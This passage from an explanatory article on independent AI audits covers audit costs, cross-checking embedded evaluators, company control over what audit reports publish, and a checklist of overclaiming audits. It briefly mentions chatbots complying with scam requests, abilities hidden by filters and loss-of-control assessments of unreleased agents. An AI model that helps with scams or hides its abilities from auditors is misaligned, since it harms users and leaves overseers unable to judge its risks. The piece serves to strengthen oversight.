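| Typical blind spot | Threats outside the agreed scope | Abilities hidden by filters, and anything that happens internally |

At the prices used earlier, a text-only test of one threat model costs about $24,000, so the $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would pay for about 42 such tests. They could cover fraud, medical advice, discrimination and dozens of other everyday harms, but wouldn't reveal what unreleased agents do on the company's servers. The single deep audit is probably the better purchase for assessing loss of control, while the 42 tests are better for harms that appear in ordinary replies.

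Outside auditors can also check the work of embedded evaluators. If embedded evaluators report that the public chatbot complies with 0.1% of scam requests, and outsiders repeatedly find 5% with similar prompts, someone has made a mistake or the product has changed. Embedded evaluators could make these checks easier by publishing some findings in a form that others can test from an ordinary account.

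### Who controls what gets published?

An evaluator with full access is of limited use to the public if the company controls the report. In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the talks, who said the companies were worried about trade secrets.

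The companies' replies suggest that the disagreement is partly about what counts as control. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. A single sentence in a report could include both the size of a training run, which may be a legitimate secret, and the finding that the company's monitoring failed, which a company would remove to protect its reputation.

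METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows one way to divide control of a public report between the evaluator and the companies it evaluates. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Under this arrangement, the evaluator decides the conclusions, but a company can still withhold the facts that would make them convincing. A reasonable minimum for any redacted audit is to disclose the redactions and whether the findings depend on them, as METR did in its later study of Anthropic.

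Letting companies block audit reports can mislead the public more than letting them redact parts. Suppose auditors carry out ten audits and find serious problems in four. If companies block three of those four reports, the public sees seven reports, only one of which describes serious problems. The rate of serious problems appears to be 14% when it is actually 40%, even though every published report is accurate.

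If auditors announce an audit in advance, people will notice when no report follows. Apollo and Transluce both announced their work with OpenAI beforehand. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to find out what it wasn't allowed to examine, even if OpenAI withholds some details.

A simple label showing whether the developer took part also helps. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's past assessments and marks which were partnerships with the developer. The assessments of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were partnerships, while those of DeepSeek's models, whose weights anyone can download, had no company involvement.

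### Signs that an audit claims more than it tested

- The report calls the system "safe" or says it "passed" without naming the threats tested.
- It doesn't list any threats that the auditor left out.
- It names a product, but not the version, the dates or which safeguards were on.
- It describes the access as "full", "independent" or "black-box" without saying what the auditor could see and do.
- It treats a failure to find an ability as proof that the ability is absent, and gives little detail about how hard the auditor tried.
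- It gives the number of prompts but no margin of error, or an average that could hide the worst replies.
- It draws conclusions about a whole category of harm from one kind of test, or about a whole company from one product.
- It leaves out who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could redact or block the report.
- It makes predictions without stating the assumptions behind them or what would make them out of date.
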